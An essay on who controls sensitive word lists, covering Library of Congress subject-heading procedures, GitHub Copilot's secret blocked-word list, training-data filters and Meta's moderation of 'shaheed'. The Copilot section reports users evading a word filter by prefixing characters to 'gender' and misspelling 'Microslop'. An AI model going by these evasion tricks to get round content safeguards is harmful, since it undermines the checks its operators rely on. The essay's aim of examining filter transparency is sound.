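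Until June 2024, the Library held monthly editorial meetings that outside librarians could attend. It then made them quarterly and broadened their subject matter. In response, 211 people and organisations signed a letter objecting that librarians would have less say on individual proposals and fewer chances to learn how the process worked. For the January meeting, the Library limited attendance to 75, although the cooperative cataloguing programme had about 290 full institutional members. The places filled within hours. After complaints, the Library lifted the limit, and more than 100 people attended.

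### Funnels and advisory groups

Few cataloguers know the rules well enough to write a successful proposal alone, so many work through funnels. The Library's page *What is a SACO funnel?* defines a funnel as a group of libraries or cataloguers who contribute headings together, with one person or institution as coordinator. Some funnels cover a subject, such as music or Judaica, and others cover a region, such as Hawaii and the Pacific. Beginners can join, and members who might face retaliation for work on a disputed subject can take part without putting their names on a proposal.

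Some funnels check proposals before submitting them to the Library of Congress. The Library's *SACO Law Funnel Project* describes one in which administrators review each draft and send it to a group of law cataloguers for blind comment before the coordinator submits it. This catches mistakes early and saves the Library's staff some work.

A funnel can propose a heading but cannot vote on it. Outsiders have a more regular role in two smaller vocabularies, through an advisory group the Library has set up for each. One vocabulary covers groups of people, such as a book's creators or intended readers, and the other covers kinds of work, such as novels or maps. The Library has no advisory group for the subject headings, its most widely used and most disputed vocabulary.

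### From "Slaves" to "Enslaved persons"

The best-known recent success of a funnel, the revision of "Slaves", took about a year and a half. The Library of Congress had rejected a proposal to revise the term by October 2021, according to Columbia University Libraries' *On Outdated and Harmful Language in Library of Congress Subject Headings* (2021). Rowena Griem of Yale University decided to try again. Her colleagues were disheartened by the long struggle over "Illegal aliens", and she wanted to show them that a change was possible, according to her slides for *Approaches to Addressing Problematic Language in Controlled Vocabularies* (Griem, 2023). She argued that slavery is a state imposed on people, not what they are.

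Griem began working with the African American Subject Funnel Project in early 2022, and they submitted changes to sixty related records. The Library of Congress announced in March 2023 that it would adopt "Enslaved persons". Changing one word required so much work because it also appeared in other headings and in links between records. In the Library's list of changes, "Child slaves" became "Enslaved children" and "Christian slaves" became "Enslaved Christians", each with the former heading as a cross-reference. Cataloguers also had to correct records whose own names stayed the same, such as "Emancipation Day (British West Indies)", because they linked to a broader term that contained the old word.

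Other funnels have had similar results. In 2024 the Medical Funnel got "Hearing impaired" changed to "Hard of hearing people". The Library's specialists worked with outside cataloguers on several of these projects and made sure related headings and shelf numbers changed too.

Every library that used the old heading then has to update its catalogue. A computer can do much of this when one heading replaces another. Emory Libraries' *Cataloging for change* describes an automated process that updates existing records after changes such as "Blacks" to "Black people". Automation fails when the new heading has a narrower meaning. In 2020 the Library refused to change "Juvenile delinquents" to "Juvenile prisoners", partly because staff would have had to examine the whole file to apply the new term accurately. Many young offenders never go to prison, so the new heading would not have fitted every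 book.

The US National Library of Medicine publishes a new edition of its vocabulary, Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), once a year. As part of the same annual cycle, its staff replace changed headings in the library's database of medical articles. A researcher may wait months for a new term but knows when to expect it. Coordinating these updates is easier for MeSH because one institution maintains both the vocabulary and the main database that uses it. Library of Congress subject headings are in thousands of separate catalogues, and some of the libraries that keep those catalogues have no staff to update them.

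### The pause in 2025

The Library of Congress moved its catalogue to a new system in 2025 and put most SACO work on hold. Its *Tentative Monthly List 05 LCSH (May 2025)* (2025) includes a proposal to change "African American History Month" to "Black History Month". Comments on that list were due by 23 March 2026, so the proposal was still undecided ten months after May 2025.

According to ALIA ACORD, an Australian cataloguing group, the Library of Congress resumed maintenance in January 2026 "after a prolonged pause". By August, its index included tentative lists for that month. The Library was slower to explain its decisions. It did not issue its Summary of Decisions for February 2025 until April 2026, so a cataloguer whose proposal failed could have waited more than a year to find out what to fix.

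### The dispute over form subdivisions

In January 2026, the Library also announced a much larger change, outside the procedure for individual headings. From 2 February, it would stop adding form subdivisions to new catalogue records. A form subdivision is the part at the end of a heading that identifies the kind of work, such as "Fiction" in "African Americans--Fiction". The Library now puts that information in a separate field. This should simplify cataloguing and help readers narrow a search by kind of work, if their library's catalogue has that option.

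The Library had announced the plan a year earlier, so the month's notice applied only to the date. During that year critics asked questions, including a set that a working group of the American Library Association sent in September 2025 with the support of several library organisations. The ALA Core SAC Working Group on $v Retention complains in its *Response to the Library of Congress' Genre/Form Subdivisions Announcement* (2026) that the Library answered many of these questions only when it announced its final decision. The answers could inform librarians, but they came too late to prompt a discussion that might change the plan.

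Grover (2026) circulated the results of a survey with 699 responses in *Report of the ALA Core SAC Working Group on $v Retention*. The results suggest that the plan was not widely known and that many libraries would struggle to make up for the loss.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Respondents who had not known of the plan | 55% |
| Respondents to a question on the change who opposed it | 71% |
| Respondents to the same question who supported it | 14% |
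| Public catalogues with no separate search by kind of work | 60% |
| Libraries without the time or knowledge to add the subdivisions themselves | 67% |

Librarians who disliked the plan had more reason to answer a survey from a group formed to keep the subdivisions, so the 71 per cent may well be too high. The figures on catalogues and staff time are less open to that objection and matter more, because a library that copies the Library's records has to deal with the effects of the decision.

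In principle, other libraries can continue as before. CCS, a group of Illinois public libraries with a shared catalogue, notes in its *Summary of "Report on the Elimination of Subfield V"* (2026) that the new rule covers only records that the Library's staff make in its new editing software. The Library had also said in January that it had no plan to delete the records for form subdivisions in its main vocabulary.

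But within weeks, the Library proposed deleting such records from its separate vocabulary for children's books. Tomaras (2026) argued in *Deletions of authority records with $v in the CYAC (children's subjects) vocabulary* that this would make it impractical for libraries to keep using "Fiction" with children's headings, despite the Library's promise. The Library approved the deletions in April. Its promise had covered a different vocabulary, but it had suggested in February that it might delete the corresponding records from the main vocabulary as soon as 2027, so Tomaras had good reason to worry.

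In June 2026 the working group invited librarians to sign two open letters. Shaw (2026), in *Invitation to sign two open letters to the Library of Congress*, explains that in one letter the signers asked for the timing and extent of any further changes. In the other, they asked who would belong to a discussion group on modernising the subject headings, how long it would run and what it would cover. The Library had said the group would begin in January 2027.

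### Proposed reforms

Bailund and colleagues recommend that the Library restore its open monthly meetings, create an outside advisory group for the subject headings, and give outside librarians more power over decisions in all the advisory groups. They argue that sharing responsibility among many institutions would make it harder for a government to interfere with the vocabulary. Tomaras, who chairs the working group on form subdivisions, is one of the four, so the two campaigns are not entirely independent.

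Open meetings would let librarians hear the staff's doubts about a proposed heading and answer them before the decision, instead of reading about them months later. But the meetings might have made little difference to form subdivisions, because the Library decided those as a matter of policy. An advisory group could discuss policy, but the Library would also have to commit to answering questions before it decides, since the questions sent in September 2025 show that asking early is not enough.

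More consultation would also take time from staff who already cap their lists at 200 proposals. Funnels save some of that time by doing research and checking drafts, though cataloguers at other institutions do most of that work. If the Library added meetings without adding staff, it could make better decisions but consider fewer headings.

### The words that stopped GitHub Copilot

The 2021 version of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, came with a list of 1,170 blocked words in coded form, so users could not simply read it. According to New York University's *Banned*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist there, found that the entries included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist" as well as offensive terms. Copilot would not respond to text containing a listed word or suggest code containing one.

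Dolan-Gavitt called the method "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there to avoid embarrassment, not to protect users from offensive text. That is plausible, since a programmer is unlikely to take offence at the word "Israel" in a table of countries, but a company might fear what its model would write after it.

Users later reported that Copilot also stopped working at the word "gender". In the GitHub forum thread *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a user who worked in fashion wrote that age and gender were a basic and entirely apolitical part of the data. Another user called the behaviour "unexpected and undocumented". A third suggested adding characters to the front of the word as a workaround. A saved copy of the thread has no reply from GitHub's staff.

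In a blog post, zibowangkangyu described asking Copilot to write a series of short functions, each calculating a statistic about a city. Copilot wrote the function for the percentage of people who had been to university but stalled on the ones for immigrants and transgender people. The blogger suspected a filter on certain words, but also considered that programmers might analyse these groups less often, so the model had been trained on fewer examples. Without the list or an error message, a user could not easily tell a deliberate block from a weakness in the model.

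GitHub has described its filters only in general terms. *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, Salva's guide for customers, explains that the company tests prompts for hate speech, sexual content, violence and evidence of self-harm, and for relevance to software. It also checks responses for toxic language and relevance, and cuts short or discards those that fail. GitHub has told users that its filters block offensive language and avoid suggestions in "sensitive contexts", and has given them an address for reports. Neither "communist" nor "gender" fits the guide's categories of harm, and a programmer's work on a customer database is clearly relevant to software.

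GitHub's 2026 description of Copilot Chat is no more specific. Some users have reported that Chat handles "gender" normally while code completion still stops at the word. None of GitHub's descriptions mentions the 1,170 words, so outsiders cannot tell which of those words, if any, the company still blocks.

### Whether to keep the entries secret

The best argument for secrecy is that it protects people from those who would use a published list to learn which words to avoid. Somebody who wants to post abuse can misspell a listed insult or choose another one. Sellers of illegal goods often use code words, and publishing the ones a company has discovered would show the sellers which ones still work.

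Keeping a word list secret protects a visible filter much less than this suggests, because a user whose message disappears can guess why. In 2026, PC Gamer's *Microsoft banned the word Microslop in its Copilot Discord server* reported on a filter in a chat room for users of Microsoft's AI products. When users found they could not post the mocking name "Microslop", they switched to spellings such as "microsl0p", and Microsoft then restricted access to the room. Microsoft later said it had added temporary filters against spam. The filter applied to a chat room rather than an AI model, but users evade both kinds in the same way. The programmers who disguised the word "gender" did not need a published list either.

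The harm done by evading a block also depends on the word. If a programmer gets around a block on "Palestine", the likely result is a working list of countries, so a company that publishes this entry risks little beyond embarrassment. But publishing a code word for selling stolen data could help somebody do harm. A developer could therefore publish the ordinary and disputed words and withhold the few dangerous entries.

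Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Cataloguers found the technical error in the feminism proposal because they could read it, and they had a month to object. With a secret filter, people can complain only after it has affected them, and only if they suspect it exists. The owner of a web page deleted from training data gets no sign of the deletion. Publishing the list would probably invite campaigns over every political word, as companies may object, and staff would have to read many repetitive emails. But some of those emails would contain evidence the company had missed.

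Developers can also give outsiders partial information without publishing every entry.

| Option | What outsiders gain | What it leaves out | Help for evaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published categories | They know what the filter is meant to catch | Whether each entry belongs in its category | Very little |
| Access for auditors | An independent person checks the actual entries | Others cannot test the auditor's judgment | None, if the auditor keeps the entries confidential |
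| Removal logs | They learn how much text the filter removed, and of what kind | The reasons for choosing an entry | Some, if the log names the entries |
| Stated reasons | The person affected learns that a filter acted and why | Pages deleted from training data, whose owners see no message | Little, since that person already knows something went wrong |

Readers can't find mistaken entries in a list if they see only its categories. GitHub's categories sound reasonable, and only someone who has seen the entries would know that they include "communist", which is not a form of hate speech. An auditor could ask the company to justify the word or remove it. But one auditor will not know every dialect or profession, and may miss a mistaken entry that a nurse or a Welsh speaker would spot immediately.

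Logs help with that problem because they record what the filter does in practice. If the log for one entry shows 40,000 deleted pages, and a sample of them comes mostly from hospitals, an auditor can see that something is wrong without medical training. Logs of users' prompts are harder to share because prompts can contain private information. A company could publish totals for each category and let auditors read a sample with names removed.

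For a product like Copilot, explaining why a suggestion was withheld would probably do the most good for the least effort. If Copilot had shown a short message that a filter had withheld the suggestion as sexual content, the person in fashion would have known that a filter was the problem and that it had misjudged the word. The blogger would not have needed to run an experiment, and someone trying to evade the filter would have learned almost nothing new.

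### Why a new list does not repair an old model

If a filter checks prompts or responses, removing a word from the filter's list takes effect as soon as the company updates the system, without any change to the model. GitHub could allow "gender" today, and Copilot could complete the next line of code that contained it.

Removing a word from a training-data filter does not change models that have already been trained. A model learns by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to fit its training text. If the developer deleted pages about same-sex marriage before training, those pages had no influence on the parameters. Correcting C4's word list now would change only later datasets and leave T5 and LaMDA as they are. A library can replace an offensive heading more easily because the book it describes was on the shelf all along.

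A developer could train a new model on the restored data or, at less expense, continue training the old model on the missing pages. C4's word list removed 42 billion tokens and left 156 billion. Suppose reviewers judged a third of the removed text, 14 billion tokens, to be harmless. Training a new model on everything once would take 170 billion tokens, while the old model would need only the 14 billion it had missed, about 8 per cent as many.

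Training an existing model further may be less reliable than starting again. Training on a large amount of new text about a few subjects can make a model worse at other things, so developers often mix in some of the older material. Using equal amounts of each doubles the training to about 16 per cent of a full run. The developer then has to test whether the model has learned what it missed. Even if it has learned more facts about same-sex marriage, later training on how to answer questions might still make it avoid the subject.

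Either repair requires the missing pages. A developer with a removal log can find the pages that the filter removed because of a particular word. Without a log, the developer has to rerun the old filter on the original collection, if it still has a copy. Some developers instead give the model a search tool so it can read relevant pages when a user asks a question. This helps with facts that the tool can find, but the model still lacks what it would have learned from the missing pages about how people discuss the subject.

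Adding a word to a training filter does not change existing models either, because they keep what they learned from pages the new entry would have removed. A developer that changes such a list should state which of its models were trained on data filtered with the old version, since users cannot work that out from the new one.

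## Whose objection counts

Once people can see a list of sensitive terms, they can object to it, and whoever keeps the list has to decide which objections matter. A person or group has standing on a term if the people who choose the terms recognise that person's or group's claim to be heard. The people choosing must then consider the objection, but they may still reject it.

People who comment on a proposed subject heading don't need any connection with the subject. The Library of Congress' *Tentative Monthly List 09 LCSH (September 2026)* (2026) included "Hymns, Kurdish". A member of a Kurdish church could write in about it, and so could someone who had never heard a Kurdish hymn. The Library still has to decide how much weight to give each comment.

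### Five groups with a claim

When the Library changed "Hearing impaired" to "Hard of hearing people" in 2024, at least five groups could have claimed a say. People who are hard of hearing are the ones being named. Many people who search with the heading, such as parents, teachers and students, have no hearing loss and need a term they can guess. Audiologists can tell whether the heading covers the same people as the books do. The institution that pays for a catalogue has to find staff to correct its records. The public supports many libraries through taxes, though most people have no opinion on this heading.

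These claims mostly concern different parts of the decision, so they conflict less than they seem to. A cross-reference from the word searchers know will lead them to the books whichever term the Library approves. Audiologists' knowledge matters most for what the heading covers, and the cost of correcting records matters most for when to change it. Neither is much of a reason to call people by a name they dislike, so the people described have the strongest claim over the wording itself.

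The claims are harder to separate on a filter list. A filter has no cross-references, so when it blocks a user's question, it doesn't direct the user to another word that would lead to the answer.

### The argument for the people described

A bad name mostly harms the people it describes, and they usually know best which names they use and which ones insult them. If the main say should go to those with the most at stake and the best knowledge, it should go to the people described. Bailund and colleagues would give those people's own sources priority even over published works.

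The claim about harm is strongest for groups that people are born into or can't easily leave. It is weaker when a label names a viewpoint, as "Holocaust denial literature" does, because a flattering name can mislead people outside the group. Religions are somewhere in between. For example, in 2018 the leaders of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints asked people to stop calling its members Mormons. Members hold beliefs that others reject, but many were born into the church and the name is part of family life.

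The claim about knowledge is true of individuals but less useful for groups, because members disagree and their preferences change. According to a Library of Congress list, the headings "Jewish transsexuals" and "Jewish transgender people" both became "Jewish trans people" in April 2026. Some people still call themselves transsexual and mean something narrower by it than "trans", but only one term can be the heading.

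The argument also works only if somebody can report what the group wants. Spokespeople often appoint themselves, and an organisation with a good website may have few members. Bailund and colleagues endorse a rule from a working group of the American Library Association that would keep two kinds of organisation off the Library's advisory groups: those that "purport to speak for marginalized communities" but shut out the voices of their members, and those whose experts harm such communities.

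The part of the rule about shutting out voices is fairly easy to apply. An association for autistic people whose board includes only parents would fail, and anyone could check who is on the board. The part about harm is much harder to apply, because the two sides in a dispute over a name often accuse each other of causing harm. Whoever applies this part has to decide which side is right before hearing from either.

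These objections don't rule out a more limited principle. When a label describes who people are and their preference can be reliably found out, the group's own name for itself should be the default, and anyone who wants a different name has to give a reason. When a label describes an opinion, the name its holders prefer is one piece of evidence among several.

### Headings for Indigenous peoples

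Native American nations come closest to meeting those conditions, because many have governments that can state an official name. The guiding principle of the Library of Congress's interim guidelines is to consult the community that a heading describes. A cataloguer who proposes a heading must show that the people themselves prefer that name, and clear proof of this satisfies the research requirement.

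Under the guidelines, cataloguers should first look for a website or publication by the group itself, which most recognised tribal nations have. If there isn't one, they should try to contact the group, preferably its government, an elder or its historic preservation office, and record any attempt that fails. They may rely on outside scholars only if that fails, and ideally on ones who have spoken to the group. Members of a US tribe can also write to the Library directly about their own heading.

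The Library used to write most of these names as the tribe's name followed by "Indians". Under the guidelines, each group decides the form of its name and may keep "Indians". Banning the word everywhere would have been easier to apply, but it would have overruled the nations that still use it.

Consultation is harder where there is no single government to ask. An ethnic group may be split among several tribal nations, and a nation may include several ethnic groups. Some tribes have no federal or state recognition. The Library accepts weaker evidence for peoples outside North America because language barriers often prevent direct contact. It has to rely on research for peoples with no living members.

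The general heading "Indians" raised the problem of representation on a much larger scale, since no government speaks for all the Indigenous peoples of the Americas. The Library of Congress' *Project Overview* describes a group that the Library set up in 2024 to advise on such headings. Its nine members from outside the Library are all librarians or other information professionals, and they come from peoples including the Tonawanda Seneca, Tsimshian, Hopi, Blackfeet and Native Hawaiians. They meet monthly, decide which headings to review first, and gather evidence from Indigenous communities. The Library's project lead, Amy Phillips, is Mixtec and Zapotec.

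On the group's recommendation, the Library's specialists proposed replacing "Indians" with "Indigenous peoples--America". The first round changed or cancelled 179 headings, and the Library of Congress lists the approval date as 14 May 2026. Readers who look under "American Indians" or the old heading will find cross-references to the new one. A second round is under way on headings such as "Indians of North America".

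Nine advisers can't represent hundreds of nations, and nobody in those nations elected them to choose a common name. Some Native people prefer "American Indian" to "Indigenous". The Library's solution is still sensible because it consults the advisers on the general term and lets each nation choose its own name. It also limits the extra work, since the Library has changed the headings but will update the book records in its own catalogue only when its workload allows.

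The Alaska Library Network's *Alaska Native Subject Headings* describes a project to build a more local vocabulary. The project seeks approval as well as advice from Alaska Native organisations and individuals. Its terms will go into the statewide catalogue, and its committee plans to work with the Library's consultants.

Consultation can also catch plain errors. A Library of Congress list from November 2024 included a proposal to change "Ngā Ruahine (New Zealand people)" to "Ngā Rauru (New Zealand people)", with "Ngāruahine" as a cross-reference. Ngāruahine and Ngā Rauru are separate iwi (tribes) from the same region. Checking with either iwi would have prevented the mistake, which would have led readers looking for one to books on the other.

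### Māori Subject Headings

Māori librarians in New Zealand helped create a subject vocabulary, Ngā Upoko Tukutuku (the Māori Subject Headings), rather than only advising on someone else's. Its terms are in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and are arranged according to Māori ideas of how subjects are related. In Open Shelf's *He reo e korerotia ana he reo ka ora* (2018), a participant recalls that the working group's first task was to develop 500 terms, and describes the difficulty as reconciling two views of the world.

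A working group called Te Whakakaokao creates new headings and deals with problems in old ones. According to the National Library of New Zealand's *Te Whakakaokao*, the group takes direction from a governance group representing the National Library, the country's general library association (LIANZA) and Te Rōpū Whakahau, the association of Māori who work in libraries and information. The vocabulary can therefore be called community-governed only with the qualification that Māori share control with two national institutions.

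Māori has dialects, so any single approved term will favour some speakers over others. The National Library of New Zealand's *How Ngā Upoko Tukutuku works* describes a good way of handling disagreement about words, in which alternative terms lead to the approved one and the record names, where possible, the iwi a dialect word comes from. A speaker whose word isn't the heading can still find it in the record.

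They have also limited what others can do with the terms. The National Library of New Zealand's *Ngā Upoko Tukutuku* warns that the list is not a dictionary and has no authority outside libraries and archives. The licence in the library's *Ngā Upoko Tukutuku metadata* lets anyone copy the data if they credit the governance group, but not sell it or publish an altered version. Shutterstock's engineers had no such protection for their word list, and might not have wanted any, when Google used it to decide which web pages to delete.

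Te Rōpū Whakahau has also challenged the idea that Māori should have a say only over material about Māori. Its *Māori Subject Headings position statement* (2015) calls for libraries to apply Māori subject headings to every item they hold. In a commentary on the statement, Te Rōpū Whakahau (2015) explains that young people who grew up speaking Māori will want to read about everything else too. A teenager looking for a book on volcanoes has a claim, as a searcher, to search in her own language, although the heading for volcanoes describes nobody. An argument based only on who is described would miss that claim.

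### How the Homosaurus board works

The Homosaurus is an international vocabulary of LGBTQ terms. According to the Homosaurus website, archives and libraries in several countries were already using an early version when K.J. Rawson, director of the Digital Transgender Archive, adopted it in 2015. Rawson and Jack van der Wel then put it online in a form that other institutions could link to, and founded an editorial board in 2016.

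St-Amour et al. (2026) describe the Homosaurus board as eight to ten queer and trans information professionals and academics who met monthly to review suggested terms, make revisions and discuss new language. Anyone can suggest a term, and Homosaurus' *Contact Us* says the board will consider all proposals quarterly and is open to new members. By February 2025, when the vocabulary was being translated, the Homosaurus Collective's *Board Descriptions and Structure* (2025) had set out a larger organisation.

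| Vocabulary | Who decides on a term | Part played by the people described |
|---|---|---|
| Library of Congress headings for Indigenous peoples | Library of Congress staff | Each nation's own preference is the best evidence; nine consultants advise on general terms |
| Māori Subject Headings | A working group directed by three library bodies | Māori library workers' association is one of the three |
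| Homosaurus | Its editorial board | Board members are themselves queer or trans |

Members of the Homosaurus board know the language from their own lives, and they don't have to persuade an outside institution that a term is needed. But they are a small group of people with similar jobs. A gay farmer in his seventies may dislike "queer" because he remembers it as an insult. He has no vote on the board, though he can send in a suggestion like anyone else.

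Libraries mostly use the Homosaurus alongside a general vocabulary, as its makers intended. The Library of Congress relied on this practice when it rejected "Sexual minority high school students", a heading on the same November 2024 list. It said that "at this time" it was not desirable to qualify headings for that age group by sexual orientation or gender identity, and suggested using terms from vocabularies such as the Homosaurus. Bailund and colleagues suspect that the Library was deferring to the government. The suggestion helps only readers whose libraries have added those terms. In other libraries, a student who wants books about people like herself has to search under a broader term.

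### The dispute over "Gender-critical feminism"

The November 2024 proposal to replace the heading "Trans-exclusionary radical feminism" with "Gender-critical feminism" concerned a label for an opinion. The heading covers feminists who deny that trans women are women, a view that bears on who may use women-only spaces. The published list doesn't name the proposer. The entry lacks the mark that the Library puts on proposals from cooperating libraries, so the proposal probably came by another route.

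Supporters of the new heading could make a reasonable case. Most of these feminists call themselves "gender-critical", while "trans-exclusionary" defines them by what their opponents object to. They see their position as a defence of women's sex-based interests, and may feel that the old heading condemns it before readers open a book. The proposer also claimed that the existing term was a slur, which would count against it under H 1922, the Library's instruction sheet on offensive words.

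People who wanted to keep the heading said it was accurate and in common use. According to *LCSH, Transparency, and the Impact of Collective Action*, the cataloguers in the Gender and Sexuality Funnel, who wrote the ten-page statement against the change, cited a Merriam-Webster entry and examples of such feminists using the term themselves. They thought "gender-critical" concealed the movement's position on trans people. They also argued that the movement called the existing term a slur to present itself as a victim and avoid responsibility for harm to trans people.

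The argument about slurs mainly concerns the acronym "TERF". The Philosophers' Magazine traces it to Viv Smythe, a radical feminist blogger who supports including trans people, and says that many now consider it a slur. Others reply that calling it a slur is an attempt to control how trans people and their allies speak. In *TERF wars*, Pearce, Erikainen and Vincent describe an exam invigilator at a British university who considered the acronym a misogynist slur and complained that students had used it in their answers. A word can start as a description and become an insult through use, so the acronym's origin doesn't settle whether it is a slur.

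But the heading was the full phrase, and the acronym appeared only in cross-references. The proposed record kept both "TERF movement" and "TERF-ism"; a cataloguer posted it in the discussion that Saunders (2024) started with *LCSH Tentative Monthly List 2412 available*. The change would therefore have left the most offensive words in place, and anyone concerned mainly about the insult would have needed to ask for a different record.

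The stronger argument for the change was that people should be able to name their own movement. But readers need to know from the heading what the books are about, and "gender-critical" could describe almost any feminist who criticises ideas about how men and women should behave. A possible compromise was "Trans-Exclusionary Feminism", which the Philosophers' Magazine article uses. It avoids both the acronym and the question of whether these feminists are radical, though gender-critical feminists would probably still have disliked it.

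Trans people also had a claim to be asked, although the heading doesn't describe them. It names trans people as those excluded, and books under it discuss whether they should have access to certain places, so asking only the people described would have meant asking one side.

### Counting emails

Bailund and colleagues quote only one reason from the Library's explanation for rejecting the change, which is the 300 or more emails against it. According to the supporter's account, responses totalled nearly 400 by the January meeting. Opponents had about three weeks to organise, and they shared the open letter and the funnel's statement on mailing lists, Slack and Discord. The American Library Association's Rainbow Round Table, which represents LGBTQ library workers, also objected.

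The number of objections can't show what most of the people concerned think, because it also depends on how many opponents write in. Suppose 10,000 people hear about a proposal. If 7,000 oppose it and 5 per cent of those write, the Library receives 350 objections. It also receives 350 if only 3,500 oppose it but better mailing lists lead 10 per cent of them to write.

In its published reason, the Library gave one total for all the emails, which didn't show who had written them. It also didn't say how many people had written in favour. Librarians had a claim as professionals, because they would have to use the heading and could judge whether readers would understand it. Trans people and gender-critical feminists had other kinds of claims.

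Organisation still matters. People who take the trouble to write usually care about the result, and a heading that hundreds of cataloguers refuse to use won't work well as a shared standard. The funnel also used its organisation to find evidence. But the same funnel and other cataloguers had prepared several LGBTQ headings for that list, and the Library rejected the one for high school students, so a well-organised group that could help stop a change it opposed could still fail to get one it wanted.

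The Library could have asked commenters to state their connection to the subject and give any evidence they had. Staff could then have reported, for example, that 40 messages contained evidence about usage, that most of it favoured the existing term, and that the people the term describes preferred the other one. That would have given the losing side a reason it could check.

### Meta and the word "shaheed"

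Consultation has also changed how Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moderates the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr". Meta asked for advice on the word from the Oversight Board, a group of outsiders that Meta created and funds to review its decisions about posts and advise it on policy.

Meta keeps a list of people and organisations it considers dangerous, including terrorists. It used to remove posts that called anybody on the list "shaheed", because it treated the word as praise. By Meta's account, the word led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. But speakers of Arabic and several other languages also use it for people who die in accidents or as victims of attacks, and some parents name their children Shaheed. Meta reviewed the rule in 2020, but the people involved couldn't agree on a replacement.

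The Board took public comments, spoke with people from regions where the word is common, and published its advice in March 2024. It found the ban far too broad and recommended removing a post only if it broke another rule, for example by glorifying a terrorist, or contained one of three signs of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent or encouragement to use or carry one, or a reference to an attack that Meta had designated as terrorist or similarly violent. In July 2024 Meta said it would end the blanket ban. It had tested the Board's approach and found that it caught the most harmful posts without removing too much ordinary speech.

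When a word is filtered, the objections of people who use it can matter more than those of the people it describes. The people on Meta's list had almost no claim to decide how the word was treated. Many were dead, and few people think terrorists should decide whether others may call them martyrs. The strongest claims belonged to people who used the word, such as a journalist reporting a funeral or a family mourning a relative, and to people whom praise for terrorists might endanger.

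The Board's policy advice doesn't bind Meta, though the company has to respond to it publicly. Meta also still decides who is on its list of dangerous people, and it doesn't publish that list. So the Board could improve the rule for the word, but users couldn't check everyone the rule applied to.

### "Transgenderism" in Meta's own rules

In April 2025 the Board objected to a word that Meta itself had used. The case concerned two videos posted in the United States. One showed someone confronting a trans woman for using a women's bathroom, and the other showed a trans girl winning a girls' race. The posts referred to both as male. A majority of the Board agreed with Meta that the posts could stay up, while a minority would have removed them.

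Meta had rewritten its hateful conduct policy that January. The new version allowed users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, and Meta gave the political and religious debate about "transgenderism and homosexuality" as a reason. The Board asked Meta to remove "transgenderism" from the policy, because a company's rules should be written in neutral language.

The ending "-ism" often marks a doctrine, as in "socialism", so "transgenderism" suggests that being trans is a belief. Gender-critical feminists objected to a label others had given their opinion, while trans people object to "transgenderism" because it treats what they are as an opinion. Under the limited principle set out earlier, trans people have a much stronger case for choosing what they are called. Users can argue about gender identity without Meta adopting one side's word for it.

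The majority also distinguished between having a good objection to a word in a company's rules and having the right to stop other users from saying it, which people often confuse.

### Asking the public about model behaviour

AI companies have mostly consulted the general public about whole policies rather than particular words. In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a survey of about 1,000 people from different countries on how its models should behave. Participants ranked several answers to questions on which people's values differ, and explained their choices. OpenAI compared these rankings with those implied by its Model Spec and, where they differed, considered changing the Model Spec. It adopted some changes and put off or declined others.

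Surveying a representative sample of the public avoids the main weakness of counting emails, because the company chooses whom to ask and people with strong opinions can't flood the results. But such a sample includes very few members of any small group. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the population, a sample of 1,000 has about ten of its members. If all ten found a word insulting and everyone else was happy with it, the survey would show 99 per cent approval.

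Ten people are also too few to show what the group thinks. If five of them objected, the true share in the group could be from about 20 to 80 per cent. A company could recruit 200 members of the group separately, which would narrow the range to roughly 43 to 57 per cent if half objected. It would then have to decide how to weigh their answers against the public's. When the word is a name for their group, their answers should normally count for more.

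Anthropic had tried a more open method in 2023, when it and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot and add their own. It used the statements with broad support to train an experimental model. One of these statements was that AI should be accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, and Anthropic later added a principle based on it to the rules for Claude 3, a model released in 2024. A general sample had supported a minority's interests, but the participants had no power to make Anthropic adopt the principle or to find out why it left others out.

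## When a government sets the word

Cataloguers, readers and the people a heading describes may argue over its wording for years, and a politician may then decide it. An override is a political authority's decision to set a term without going through the vocabulary's ordinary procedure. It can introduce a new term or stop cataloguers from dropping an old one.

A legislature can hold an agency accountable without choosing its words. Congress funds the Library of Congress and can cut its budget, question its managers and tell them how to reach decisions. If Congress requires the Library to publish its procedure and listen to objections, cataloguers still weigh the evidence and may choose a heading that members dislike. An order to keep a particular heading removes that choice, whatever the evidence. China's rules for AI keyword libraries fall somewhere in between, because the state sets the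 categories and companies pick the words.

### "Illegal aliens"

The Library created the heading "Aliens, Illegal" in 1980 and changed it to "Illegal aliens" in 1993. According to the Los Angeles Times (2016), a Dartmouth College student named Padilla kept coming across the phrase in her research. She contacted fellow members of a student group that campaigned for immigrants, and in 2014 they appealed to the Library. Dartmouth formally proposed "Undocumented immigrants" that autumn.

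The Library turned the proposal down because the terms are not synonyms and because *Black's Law Dictionary* and other legal reference works used "illegal aliens". Some people who are in a country illegally don't intend to settle there, and many have documents of some kind. Cataloguers normally accept both kinds of reason, and the first is a good one, since a book about tourists who overstay their visas is not about undocumented immigrants.

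The American Library Association asked for the same change in January 2016. The Library of Congress still disliked "Undocumented immigrants", but it called a meeting of its law cataloguers, law librarians and other staff to find an alternative. On 22 March it announced that it would replace "Aliens" with "Noncitizens", partly because some readers took aliens to be beings from another planet. It would also replace "Illegal aliens", which it said had become pejorative, with two headings, "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration". The new wording would describe an act as unauthorised instead of calling people illegal.

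According to Rojas's *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term 'Illegal Aliens'*, about 6,900 catalogue records needed revising. Up to this point the ordinary procedure had worked fairly well. The staff had rejected a term that didn't fit and, after more pressure and study, had found one that fitted better.

### What Congress threatened and what it enacted

In April 2016 Diane Black, a Republican representative from Tennessee, introduced H.R. 4926, the "Stopping Partisan Policy at the Library of Congress Act", which would have made the Library keep "Aliens" and "Illegal aliens". C&RL News reported that the bill soon had 35 cosponsors, all from the Republican majority. The Federation for American Immigration Reform, which supported the bill, described the Library's plan as "blatant capitulation to political correctness". The bill went to a committee, which took no action.

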